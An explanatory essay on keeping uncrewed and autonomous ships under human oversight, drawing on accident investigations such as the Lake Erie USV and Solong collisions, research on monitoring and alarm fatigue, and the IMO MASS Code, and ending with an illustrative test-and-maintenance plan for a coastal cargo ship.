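The craft was in "adapted hold", a mode in which it returned to preset waypoints by itself if it drifted more than 150 feet (46 metres) from where the remote pilot wanted it. The pilot monitored it passively from shore, according to the NTSB findings of October 2026 summarised in Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels*. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* adds that the pilot was working from home and that the craft's navigation cameras and video recording were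 off.

At about 7:12 p.m. a 45-foot motor yacht ran over the USV at about 20 knots. The impact wrecked the USV and threw the yacht's operator to the deck, causing minor injuries. The yacht had no AIS, radar or chart plotter switched on, and the rules for a boat of its size did not require any.

The NTSB found that other boaters could hardly have seen the USV. Only about a foot of its hull showed above the water, in three-foot waves, and its fibreglass would have returned little radar signal. But the NTSB found that the USV had no proper lookout, and that passive monitoring was not enough in an area popular with recreational boats. It recommended that NOAA match its monitoring to the craft's actual level of autonomy, taking into account where the craft is and which mode it is in.

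In adapted hold, the USV could keep its position without help. The longer it did so, the more reliable it must have seemed, but the pilot could not tell from this whether boats were approaching. Holding position is also an obvious fallback for a ship that has lost contact with shore, but the collision shows that it is safe only where other vessels are unlikely to pass or can easily see the ship.

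Nobody can say whether a pilot with working cameras would have prevented the collision. A boat doing 20 knots covers a mile in three minutes. In that time, a pilot who spotted the yacht a mile away and reacted at once could have moved the USV about 185 metres sideways at 2 knots. That would probably have been enough to avoid the yacht, but a pilot who looked at the picture every five minutes could have missed its whole approach.

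### Two other collisions with small USVs

On 7 August 2024, a 16-foot autonomous vessel hit a 27-foot rowing scull on the Patapsco River in Baltimore. The rower jumped into the water just before the impact, which destroyed the scull. The vessel was undergoing a test that required its crew to disable the collision avoidance system, and people on a nearby boat were supposed to watch it.

Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* reports the US Coast Guard's findings that the observers did not stay attentive, were fewer than planned, and did not keep to the proposed test location and procedures. The Coast Guard advised operators to consider minimum numbers of observers and to tell its local port commander before switching off a safety feature.

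Weak staffing and discipline seem to explain this collision better than boredom or long experience with reliable automation. The observers were close by and the test plan made them the only protection against a collision, yet they failed to keep watch.

A collision off Britain has also yet to be explained. On 19 September 2025, the 22.4-metre crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* and the 4.58-metre USV *X18* collided in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe. *X18*, which was doing an underwater survey, sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck. *Iceni Legend*, which was taking people to a turbine, let in water at the bow but returned to port unaided. None of the six people aboard was hurt.

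MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), published in September, gives these facts but no causes. The investigation considered the conditions that day, whether the two vessels could see and communicate with each other, and the regulation of uncrewed vessels. MAIB has finished investigating and is drafting its full report, which will go to the parties for 30 days of comment. The interim report doesn't describe how anyone was monitoring *X18*, so the collision isn't yet evidence for or against remote supervision.

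### Taking back control

An operator who notices a problem still has to understand it and act. Bainbridge observed that operators in process plants often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over from automation in an emergency doesn't have that time.

The skills that fade are often the less obvious ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. A remote operator would need similar skills when a ship's position display goes wrong. Some future operators may never have served at sea, so they would have to learn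 these skills ashore.

People also differ widely in how long they take to resume control from automation. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), takeover times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. A designer who planned around the average would leave the slowest drivers without enough time.

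Ships allow minutes instead of seconds, but the time runs out sooner than it might seem. Suppose that a ship doing 16 knots raises an alert three nautical miles from an anchored vessel:

3 / 16 × 60 = 11.25 minutes

If the operator spends five minutes finishing with another ship and then four minutes working out what is happening on this one, this ship is 0.6 miles from the anchored vessel when the operator acts. If that vessel is instead approaching head-on at the same speed, the two meet after 5.6 minutes, while the operator is still working out what is happening.

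### One operator, several ships

Remote operation saves the most money if one person can look after several ships. The MUNIN project planned on one operator for every six. Few controlled experiments have tested this with ships, and those run for hours in simulators, whereas the real work would last for months. The better evidence comes from other uncrewed vehicles.

Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. With 16 missiles, performance fell significantly on three measures, and the participants were less aware of what was going on. *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007) suggests that performance drops once people are busy more than about 70 percent of the time. The missiles required frequent decisions, so supervising 12 missiles is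 not equivalent to supervising 12 ships. The 70 percent limit is more useful because an owner can apply it to any kind of work.

A simple estimate, known as fan-out, starts from how long a vehicle can run without attention (the neglect time, NT) and how long an operator then spends on it (the interaction time, IT):

maximum number of vehicles = NT/IT + 1

If a ship can run for 110 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, one operator could in theory look after 12 ships, dealing with each in turn. This works only if the ships need help at neatly spaced times. Suppose they need it at random instead, each for one-twelfth of the time on average:

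| Ships per operator | Share of time busy | Chance that another ship already needs help when one calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 6 | 50% | 35% |
| 8 | 67% | 46% |
| 12 | 100% | 62% |

The 70 percent limit would allow eight ships, but nearly half of all calls would then come while another ship needed help. The true share would be higher, because the figures in the last column apply only if someone starts on every call immediately, and calls to a lone operator have to queue.

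Ships in the same area also tend to need help at the same time. A storm, a satellite failure or a faulty software update can affect all of them within minutes. The Norwegian centre's plan to hand some of the ships to another crew works only if that crew's own ships are not in the same storm.

### Alarms that people stop answering

Several of the monitors described earlier raise more false alarms as they become more sensitive. How much harm those alarms do depends on how people react to them. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave volunteers alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About nine in ten volunteers responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true (*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, 1995).

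If a ship has one false collision alarm a day and one real one a year, only one alarm in 366 is real. An officer who followed the same pattern as the laboratory volunteers would ignore nearly all of them. Ship's officers have much more to lose than the volunteers, so they probably respond more often, but each false alarm still takes up their time and reduces their trust.

Lloyd's Register collected more than 40 million alarm events from 11 ships for *Effective Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (2025). Some cruise ships had up to 2,600 alarms a day, or one every 33 seconds. That is 18 times the acceptable rate of one every ten minutes in EEMUA 191, a widely used British guideline for industrial control rooms. On ships whose engine rooms were unattended at night, alarms disturbed the crew's rest on 63 percent of the days measured, waking engineers who were supposed to be alert the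 next morning.

Some crews respond by silencing the alarm. On the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*, which exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, the general alarm was set not to sound automatically. The rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. Transocean, the rig's owner, replied that the setting followed accepted maritime practice.

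A remote operations centre can filter alarms before anyone sees them, as the Norwegian one does. This reduces the load, but somebody has to decide in advance which alarms don't matter. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon compared results from 20 studies and found that a warning aid that was right less than about 70 percent of the time was worse than no aid. An owner could therefore improve safety by removing an unreliable alarm, provided something else covers the same danger.

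### *Solong* on autopilot

*Solong*, a 141-metre container ship with 14 people aboard, left Grangemouth in Scotland for Rotterdam on 9 March 2025, following a route it had used before. From about 1:30 the next morning it held a heading of about 150 degrees, with one slight deviation. The master, Vladimir Motin, took over the watch at 7:00 and kept it alone.

At 9:47 *Solong*, on autopilot, ran into the side of the tanker *Stena Immaculate* at about 16 knots. The tanker was anchored off the Humber with 220,000 barrels of jet fuel, which caught fire. Mark Pernia, an able seaman at *Solong*'s bow, died.

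MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2025) found that neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge. Crowley, the tanker's manager, answered that watch requirements are different for a ship at anchor, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility*. Pernia should have been the lookout on *Solong* that morning, but Motin told the court he had let Pernia help the chief engineer with repairs because visibility never fell below two nautical miles. The Maritime Executive's *Solong Captain Denies Falling Asleep Before Hitting Stena Immaculate* (2026) also reports evidence that the bridge watch alarm, which sounds unless someone on the bridge confirms at set intervals that they are present and alert, had been off, possibly for months. Motin agreed that the alarm was not in use but said this had nothing to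 do with the collision.

He denied having slept or left the bridge. He said he had seen the tanker in good time, decided to turn when he was about a mile away, and failed to disengage the autopilot. On 2 February 2026 a jury convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter, and three days later he received a six-year sentence.

The verdict did not settle whether Motin had seen the tanker, so the judge had to decide before sentencing him. In *R v Vladimir Motin*, Baker (2026) thought it more likely that Motin had kept no proper lookout for about three-quarters of an hour and had not noticed the tanker until the moment of impact or just before. The chief engineer and the cook were on the bridge with him for 20 to 30 minutes of that time. Motin did almost nothing in the minute after the collision, and he told his crew nothing about a steering problem once they had left the ship. The judge added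 that Motin's own version, if true, would have deserved a longer sentence, because he would have knowingly sailed on at full speed without sounding an alarm.

The instruments were working and, according to Crown Prosecution Service's *North Sea boat crash captain convicted over ‘exceptionally bad’ negligence* (2026), had shown the collision course for more than 30 minutes. It also says that the tanker had been visible to the naked eye for 12 minutes. That is hard to reconcile with MAIB's account, in which people reported patchy visibility of between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles. At 16 knots, a ship covers 2 nautical miles in seven and a half minutes and 0.25 in less than one.

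MAIB's interim report appears to contain its latest findings. It gives no causes, but lists watchkeeping on both ships, staffing, fatigue, maintenance and the use of the area as an anchorage among the matters for the full investigation. Until the findings of that investigation are published, the fullest explanation comes from a criminal court, which had to judge one man's conduct rather than the system around him.

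*Solong*'s autopilot held the ship's course as steadily with an inattentive captain as it would have with an attentive one. Anyone following the ship's track from an office would have seen nothing unusual until the collision, unless they had also looked at what lay ahead. However, *Solong* was a crewed ship, and one captain's gross negligence doesn't show how often others stop looking.

### What a bridge watch alarm detects

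IMO's performance standard lets a ship set the interval of its bridge watch alarm from 3 to 12 minutes. (The Maritime Executive's account of the trial gives a longer interval, 30 minutes.) When the interval runs out, a light flashes. If nobody responds, an alarm sounds on the bridge after 15 seconds, and another sounds 15 seconds later in a backup officer's or the master's cabin.

A ship doing 16 knots can travel 3.3 nautical miles at the longest setting, or a little under one at the shortest, between the last sign of activity on the bridge and the first alarm outside it.

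A watch alarm works best when the bridge is empty or the officer is asleep. Schuler (2022) describes a fishing boat, *Sage Catherine Lane*, that hit a jetty and sank on its way out of a river in Georgia after the captain put it on autopilot and left the wheelhouse unattended. A watch alarm might have brought somebody back in time, though in a narrow channel even three minutes can be too long.

An officer who is awake but not looking out is a different problem, because he can press the button without looking at the sea. If the judge was right about *Solong*, an alarm set to 12 minutes would have prompted Motin three times during the 47 minutes before the collision. Any of those prompts might have made him look up, but he might equally have pressed the button and carried on talking. Some systems also accept movement on the bridge as a sign that someone is alert. On such a system, his visitors'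 movements could have kept the alarm from sounding. Baker called it speculative to suggest that the alarm would have prevented the accident and made no finding that it would.

Motin's claim that the alarm made no difference may therefore be correct, but that doesn't justify switching it off. He could not have known in advance that he would lapse in a way the alarm might miss. A disabled watch alarm is also a hidden failure, so months of uneventful voyages gave no sign that anything was wrong. The prosecutors said they did not know why he had disabled it, so there is no evidence that false alarms led him to do so.

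### Displays, attention checks and fewer ships

Better displays help an operator who is looking at them. They can reduce the time someone needs to understand an unfamiliar situation, which matters most when one person moves between several ships. But *Solong*'s screens showed the danger for half an hour, and the pilot on Lake Erie had switched off the cameras. A clearer picture would not have helped in either case unless it also drew someone's attention. Many people in the industry still think that better equipment or lighter workloads can solve these problems.

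Attention checks usually test whether a person is present. A better check would test whether the person can find the things they are watching for. Airport security does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, and a remote operations centre could do the same with simulated vessels or faults. Wolfe's results suggest that more frequent targets should also make people miss fewer real ones. The operator's record would show how well the watch works, as a proof test does for a float switch, but only after many trials. If an operator missed 6 of 20 simulated targets, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. An operator might also dismiss a real vessel as another test, so simulated targets should look the same as real ones until the operator responds, and the software must then remove them immediately.

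**Fewer ships per operator** reduces queues and leaves more time for each problem. But *Solong* had one watchkeeper for one ship, and in Baltimore several people were watching one 16-foot craft. Fewer ships also means more hours in which nothing happens, and Cummings's volunteers were distracted almost half the time under those conditions. In the example with random calls, an operator with one ship would be idle for 92 percent of the shift. The best number is probably enough ships to keep the operator alert but not overloaded, and it would change with the weather and the traffic.

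Operators may pay closer attention if they do some of the automation's work than if their workload is reduced. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy found in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996) that people who took over a task by hand for ten minutes were better at catching the automation's failures afterwards. A remote operator could steer each ship for part of a quiet passage, which would also keep their skills in use. People make mistakes when they steer, so the owner would accept a small risk on calm days to reduce a larger one later.

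Equipment makers propose using software as the lookout instead, with a person on call. MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026) quotes MAIB's 2025 annual report as saying that humans do not make good monitors, find other things to do when they are not busy enough, and can be reluctant to use functions that would warn them. Kalevi Tervo of ABB, which develops electronic lookouts, suggests using them in good weather on the open sea, where little changes and human attention is weakest. The bridge could then be empty under certain conditions. Douglas Owen, a human factors consultant who worked on the same research project, points out that a human lookout may notice that the officer is distracted and step in, which would be very hard for software to do.

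Tervo has a product to sell, but the experiments support his choice of conditions. The arrangement still depends on what happens after the software finds something. Prosecutors in the *Solong* case said that Motin had ignored working radar alerts, so another alert on the same bridge might have achieved nothing. A more useful system would check whether the ship had changed course or speed before coming within a set distance of the obstacle, and call somebody else if it had not. At 16 knots, a distance of three miles would have left the second person 11 minutes to act. The crew couldn't satisfy this check by pressing a button, as they can with a watch alarm. Ships in crowded water routinely pass within a mile or two of each other, so the owner would have to set a much shorter distance there to limit false alarms, and the second person would have less time.

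## Rules and routines for ships without a crew

Owners can adopt all of these checks voluntarily, but they tend to let them lapse when time or money runs short. No binding international rules for autonomous ships exist yet. The closest equivalent is the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which IMO adopted in May 2026 and governments have been free to apply since 1 July. Because the code is voluntary, its provisions use "should" where a treaty would use "shall".

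### Which ships the code covers

The code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. These are ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of enclosed volume) or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). The code excludes passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships and ships on non-commercial government service, so it does not cover the ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* or the prototype *Defiant*.

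SOLAS mostly covers international voyages. The autonomous cargo ships now operating in Japan and Norway sail between domestic ports, so even a mandatory code would not automatically apply to them.

Governments can apply the code to a single function. If software navigates a fully crewed ship, the navigation provisions apply to that software even though people still do everything else.

### The trial phase and the timetable

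IMO plans an "experience-building phase" to learn from the voluntary code before making it binding. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), its safety committee was due to start on a framework for this phase in December 2026. Work on the mandatory code follows in 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) gives 2032 as the earliest date for the mandatory code and says the committee may have to revisit that date. The committee can also adopt the code before the trial phase is complete, so the binding rules may not reflect everything the trials reveal.

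Shahbakhsh (2026), in *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, warns that evidence from this phase could come mainly from narrow, promotional trials in controlled conditions. She wants owners to report near misses, machinery problems, failed transfers of control and the time spent in each mode of operation. To reveal lapses in oversight, the most useful addition would be a list of overdue tests and how long each stayed overdue.

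Some governments doubt that they are ready to oversee autonomous ships. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records the view that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to do so. One delegation also thought there was too little experience to decide whether a remote operations centre could count as part of the bridge or engine room. The adopted code leaves that decision to each ship's flag state, the country where the ship is registered.

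### A master who may be ashore

Under IMO's code, one human master is responsible for the ship at any time, although several can take turns during a voyage. The master can work ashore only while nobody is aboard. An owner who sends a repair team on a voyage should therefore send a master too, which makes travelling repair teams more expensive.

Operators should be able to understand what the software is doing, supervise it and override it. The override for the navigation system should be simple, work immediately and be independent of that system.

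Operators should also "always be able and prepared to take over". Experiments on attention suggest that few people can stay prepared through months of uneventful watches. The code calls for watch duties that keep people attentive but includes no way to measure their attention.

It sets no limit on the number of ships per operator either. Each ship needs its own document stating the minimum staff, and every flag state involved must approve the watchkeeping plan of a centre that runs several ships. If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the flag state may review the original approval. If the owner reports the change, this gives regulators a chance to notice a growing workload.

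### The envelope and the fallback state

The owner has to describe the operational envelope in writing, including the area, traffic, weather, data link and division of work between people and software. Each autonomous system also has its own narrower limits and should be able to detect when it is outside them.

If fog blinds the cameras but the radar still works well enough for safe navigation, the ship is in a degraded state and can carry on. If the radar fails too, the ship leaves its envelope and should enter a fallback state that its designers have planned, and alert the people responsible for it. If no fallback state is possible, a contingency plan applies.

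A fallback state should protect people, other ships and the environment until normal operation resumes. IMO allows for several fallback states, because anchoring may suit one place and slow steaming another. But it sets no limit on how long a ship may remain in one, and it requires only that the procedure for entering it be "able to be tested". A flag state would normally see evidence of such a test when it approves the ship. If the anchor gear seizes two years later, the failure can stay hidden until the ship needs to anchor.

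### Maintenance, surveys and software changes

The code's maintenance chapter takes up less than a page. Under it, technicians should be able to isolate a system safely, work on it and restart it. Qualified people, aboard or ashore, should be available to investigate and correct faults, and they should have the manuals. Elsewhere the code refers to "predetermined maintenance intervals", but it sets no maximum for these intervals or for the time between visits by a technician.

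A surveyor inspects and tests the whole autonomous system before the ship enters service, and examines it again every year. If the owner misses a survey, the certificate becomes invalid, which is a more direct penalty than any other provision sets for a lapse.

The yearly survey includes testing "as appropriate", which gives the surveyor a lot of discretion. On *Queen Mary 2*, two class surveys passed over the filter alarms. If the surveyor tested only a different fifth of the protective devices each year, each device would be tested every five years. By the test-interval formula, about five times as many devices would then not be working at any given time as if all were tested yearly.

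The surveyor also looks at operating records, but the ship's electronic data need only go back 30 days. At a yearly survey, an owner who kept the minimum could show about 8 percent of the year's data, which is enough to investigate a blackout from the previous week but not to see that a cooler has been clogging for months.

*Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), submitted jointly by Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the classification societies' association, quotes draft wording under which the ship would automatically record when it operated in a degraded state or carried out a fallback. The adopted code has only a general duty to log data. The log should still include these events, but the owner may delete them after a month, even though they are the best evidence of how often the ship leaves its operational envelope.

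A major software update should lead to an extra survey if it might affect the system's compatibility, security or stability. A learned model that stays the same while the world changes does not trigger one. IMO asks for testing throughout the software's life, which should cover such a model, but does not specify how or how often to test.

### Having a safeguard and proving that it works

| Provision | Lapse it would catch | Lapse it would miss | Proof at set intervals? |
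|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible master | Nobody is assigned to the ship | The master is on duty but not looking | No |
| Override | Designers left out a way to take control | The override stops working after approval | Only if the surveyor tries it |
| Operational envelope | The ship sails in weather beyond its limits | A false reading stays within the limits | No |
| Fallback state | Nobody planned for a lost data link | Equipment needed for the fallback has seized | Only if the surveyor tries it |
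| Maintenance | Nobody is available to investigate an alert | A technician postpones a job, or a fault raises no alert | No |
| Surveys | The ship goes more than a year without inspection | A fault lies in equipment that the surveyor doesn't test | Yes, yearly |
| Software changes | A supplier installs a major update without a survey | An unchanged model becomes inaccurate | Only after a change |
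| Data logging | Nobody can reconstruct last week's events | A slow change unfolds over a year | No |

Most of these provisions require an owner to have a capability, but only the surveys require anyone to check at set intervals that it still works.

Leaving out fixed intervals makes sense because a ferry that docks every night and an ore carrier crossing an ocean need different ones. Delegations at the adopting session also warned against creating unintended barriers while the technology is changing. But IMO could still require every owner to set a maximum interval for each safeguard, even if the number differs between ships.

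A record attached to the ship's certificate lists the survey requirements for each autonomous system, and the party seeking approval should propose them. Flag states can already refuse to approve a fallback state until the record specifies how often somebody will test it.

### What classification societies add

Flag states often delegate surveys to classification societies, which have more detailed rules. According to Kasimatis, DNV's rules cover the qualification of new designs and systems, remote operation, management and operator competence. DNV's frameworks help an owner show how a particular ship meets the goals in IMO's code.

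DNV also belongs to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members include its common requirements in their own rules. Three of these requirements are relevant to neglected ships.

Requirement Z27 covers condition monitoring of machinery and maintenance based on it. An owner with an approved condition-monitoring scheme can use its results in place of opening some machines for inspection, and a surveyor audits the scheme every year. The audit would catch a scheme that is documented but not followed, though it could miss a fault that the sensors can't measure and that opening the machine might have revealed.

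**Remote surveys** come under Z29, which requires a surveyor working over a video link to get the same assurance as one on board. The remote surveyor can ask a technician to lift a float switch on camera, but is less likely to notice a leak that is off camera.

Requirement E22, which the MASS Code cites, covers software updates. Before an update, someone must analyse its effects on the rest of the system. Testing follows, and there must be a way to restore the old version and a record of what changed. This is a good defence against a bad update, but it applies only when someone decides to change something, so a model can become outdated without anyone breaking the rule.

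### American guidance

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations*, issued on 1 June 2026, is guidance for its local officers. It creates no binding duties and does not put the MASS Code into effect.

Coast Guard officers may not allow fewer crew than the legal minimum on vessels the Coast Guard inspects, and the collision rules still require a lookout by sight and hearing. Owners can test remote and autonomous systems under human supervision, and the Coast Guard encourages them to record hours of use, alarms and maintenance. A regulator would need these figures to set test intervals, but recording them is voluntary, so owners with poor results may be the least likely to do it.

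The U.S. Coast Guard acknowledges that no specific regulations address autonomous technology on uninspected craft, which include many small USVs. Its officers can restrict an operation that looks unsafe. Operators should give notice beforehand and be ready to discuss the craft's sensors, operator training, what happens if the craft loses contact, and how it will keep a lookout. The list does not mention maintenance or repeated tests, so an officer following it would not learn when anyone last checked the sensors.

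The guidance exempts craft of up to 35 feet that NOAA uses only for ocean surveys or research, unless there is an immediate safety concern. The 4.8-metre USV that a yacht ran over on Lake Erie was part of a NOAA laboratory's operation and would probably be exempt. For such craft, carrying out the NTSB's recommendation on closer monitoring depends largely on NOAA's own follow-up.

### The gap for small craft

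The resolution adopting the MASS Code invites governments to apply the code to ships under 500 gross tonnage "as far as practicable", so a government can require a small USV to meet all, some or none of it. National rules may cover these ships instead, as Norway's certificate for *Reach Remote 1* shows, but the American guidance leaves routine testing to the operator.

Small craft carry less fuel and cargo than ships, and a breakdown usually does less damage. The people most at risk are in other boats. They cannot inspect the uncrewed vessel or tell from its smooth track that nobody is monitoring it.

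Most of these craft return to base often enough for a short test before each launch. The operator could cut the data link to see whether the craft stops, then ask someone in another boat to confirm that its lights and AIS signal work. A local officer could require operators to include the results in the notice they already give.

### An illustrative plan for a coastal cargo ship

The following plan is an illustration. The ship is invented, and no regulator or classification society has set these limits.

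A 90-metre container ship sails with nobody aboard between two ports 250 nautical miles apart. At 12.5 knots, each passage takes 20 hours, and each port call lasts four. The ship returns to its home port, where the technicians are based, every 48 hours.

| Item | Normal routine | Limit | If the limit is reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit by technicians | Every 4 days | 7 days | No departure |
| Standby pumps | Shore staff swap the running and standby pumps weekly | 14 days | No departure |
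| Standby generator | Shore staff start it under load in port monthly | 45 days | No departure |
| Alarms and trips | Technicians test each one from sensor to action every 3 months | 4 months | No departure |
| Fallback state | Shore staff cut the link near the port and watch the ship anchor itself every 3 months | 4 months | No departure |
| Independent position check | Software makes one every hour | 2 hours | Fallback state at sea |
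| Object detector | Frozen, with a human review every 3 months | 4 months | Sail only with a master and lookout aboard |

The seven-day limit on visits comes from estimates for three Mediterranean cargo ships. With checks from shore, an engine like theirs has about a 95 percent chance of running for a week without needing maintenance, a new part or a repair.

**Alarms and trips** take only about two hours a week to test on a ship with 100 of them, since technicians need to test about eight a week at 15 minutes each. At the illustrative rate of 0.02 hidden failures per device per year, and assuming the tests catch every failure, an average of 0.25 devices would be in a failed state at any time, compared with one if the technicians tested yearly.

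**The position check** compares the satellite position with radar distances to charted landmarks and with the depth. The alarm sounds at a difference of 500 metres. In the worst case, a false drift of half a knot is just under that limit at one check and continues for an hour until the next:

500 + 926 = 1,426 metres, or 0.77 nautical miles

If the route stays at least 2 miles from any danger, the operators still have a margin of 1.2 miles, which the drift would take about two and a half hours to cover. One missed check cuts that time to about an hour and a half, so the plan doesn't allow a second missed check. An operator also compares the radar picture with the chart once per watch, in case the software is wrong.

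When the position check is overdue, the ship slows to 5 knots and the operator steers it by radar and depth to one of several anchorages along the route. If these are 25 miles apart, the nearest is at most two and a half hours away. The anchorages should be clear of busy leisure routes, as the Lake Erie collision showed. A tug must be able to reach the ship within 12 hours, because SOLAS generally requires only 18 hours of emergency power on a cargo ship.

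**The object detector** stays unchanged between reviews. Reviewers check a sample of recent images, including some in which the detector found nothing, until they have covered at least 299 objects. If the detector missed any, the ship sails with a lookout until the supplier finds out why. A new version has to pass the same review and run for a month without controlling anything.

Most overdue tests should keep the ship in port rather than stop it at sea, where stopping is itself dangerous. Before each departure from the home port, software compares every test deadline with the planned return date. If a test would come due during the round trip, the ship doesn't sail until someone has done it. A surveyor from the classification society, independent of the owner, can grant one extension of up to seven days, but not on the grounds that earlier tests found no faults.

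The owner should enter these limits in the record attached to the ship's certificate, which has a space for limitations other than weather and geography. A ship that sailed with an overdue test would then be outside its approved envelope, and the surveyor could check the job records against the deadlines each year.

The departure lock can also fail unnoticed. Every three months, a technician should enter a false overdue date and confirm that the lock stops the ship from sailing. The test records should contain measurements, such as the pressure each pump reached, because a ticked box is easier to fake.

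This plan would still miss faults that nobody thought to test for. Frequent visits also give technicians more chances to make a mistake, so the same person shouldn't work on both pumps of a pair on the same day.

### Whether crewless ships can afford the limits

Owners remove the crew to save money, and on long routes a ship that needs a technician every week saves much less. A 14-day ocean crossing would exceed the seven-day limit halfway through. If the ship spent a day in port after every seven at sea to meet the limit, the owner would lose an eighth of the ship's time. A travelling repair team would avoid the stops, but it would need cabins, food, lifeboats and, under the MASS Code, a master.

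Doubling the limit to 14 days would allow the crossing, but by the Mediterranean estimate, about one crossing in ten would involve a job that needed someone on board. More redundancy would lower the risk, and a long record from similar ships might eventually justify the longer limit.

Short routes are different. If the tests added half an hour to each of the coastal ship's 182 yearly calls at its home port, they would take 91 hours, or about 1 percent of the year. Technicians would have to visit anyway, because removing the crew barely reduces the maintenance work, as Eriksen found, and nearly all of it then has to happen in port. The limits mainly set the latest date for visits the owner already has to pay for.

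Short routes may not be profitable. Ships on them often have small crews, so removing the crew saves less in wages, and the owner still has to pay for the remote operations centre and the duplicate machinery. An owner can test the business case by budgeting from the start for maintenance visits, tests and a few cancelled departures. If the ship makes money only when those are left out, its managers will be under pressure to skip visits and tests and to sail when they should cancel.

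Kasimatis expects decision-support tools, remote centres and limited remote control to become widespread well before fully autonomous international shipping does. If he is right, strict limits on unattended running would affect few ships in the next several years, and experience with those ships could provide the evidence for relaxing the limits.
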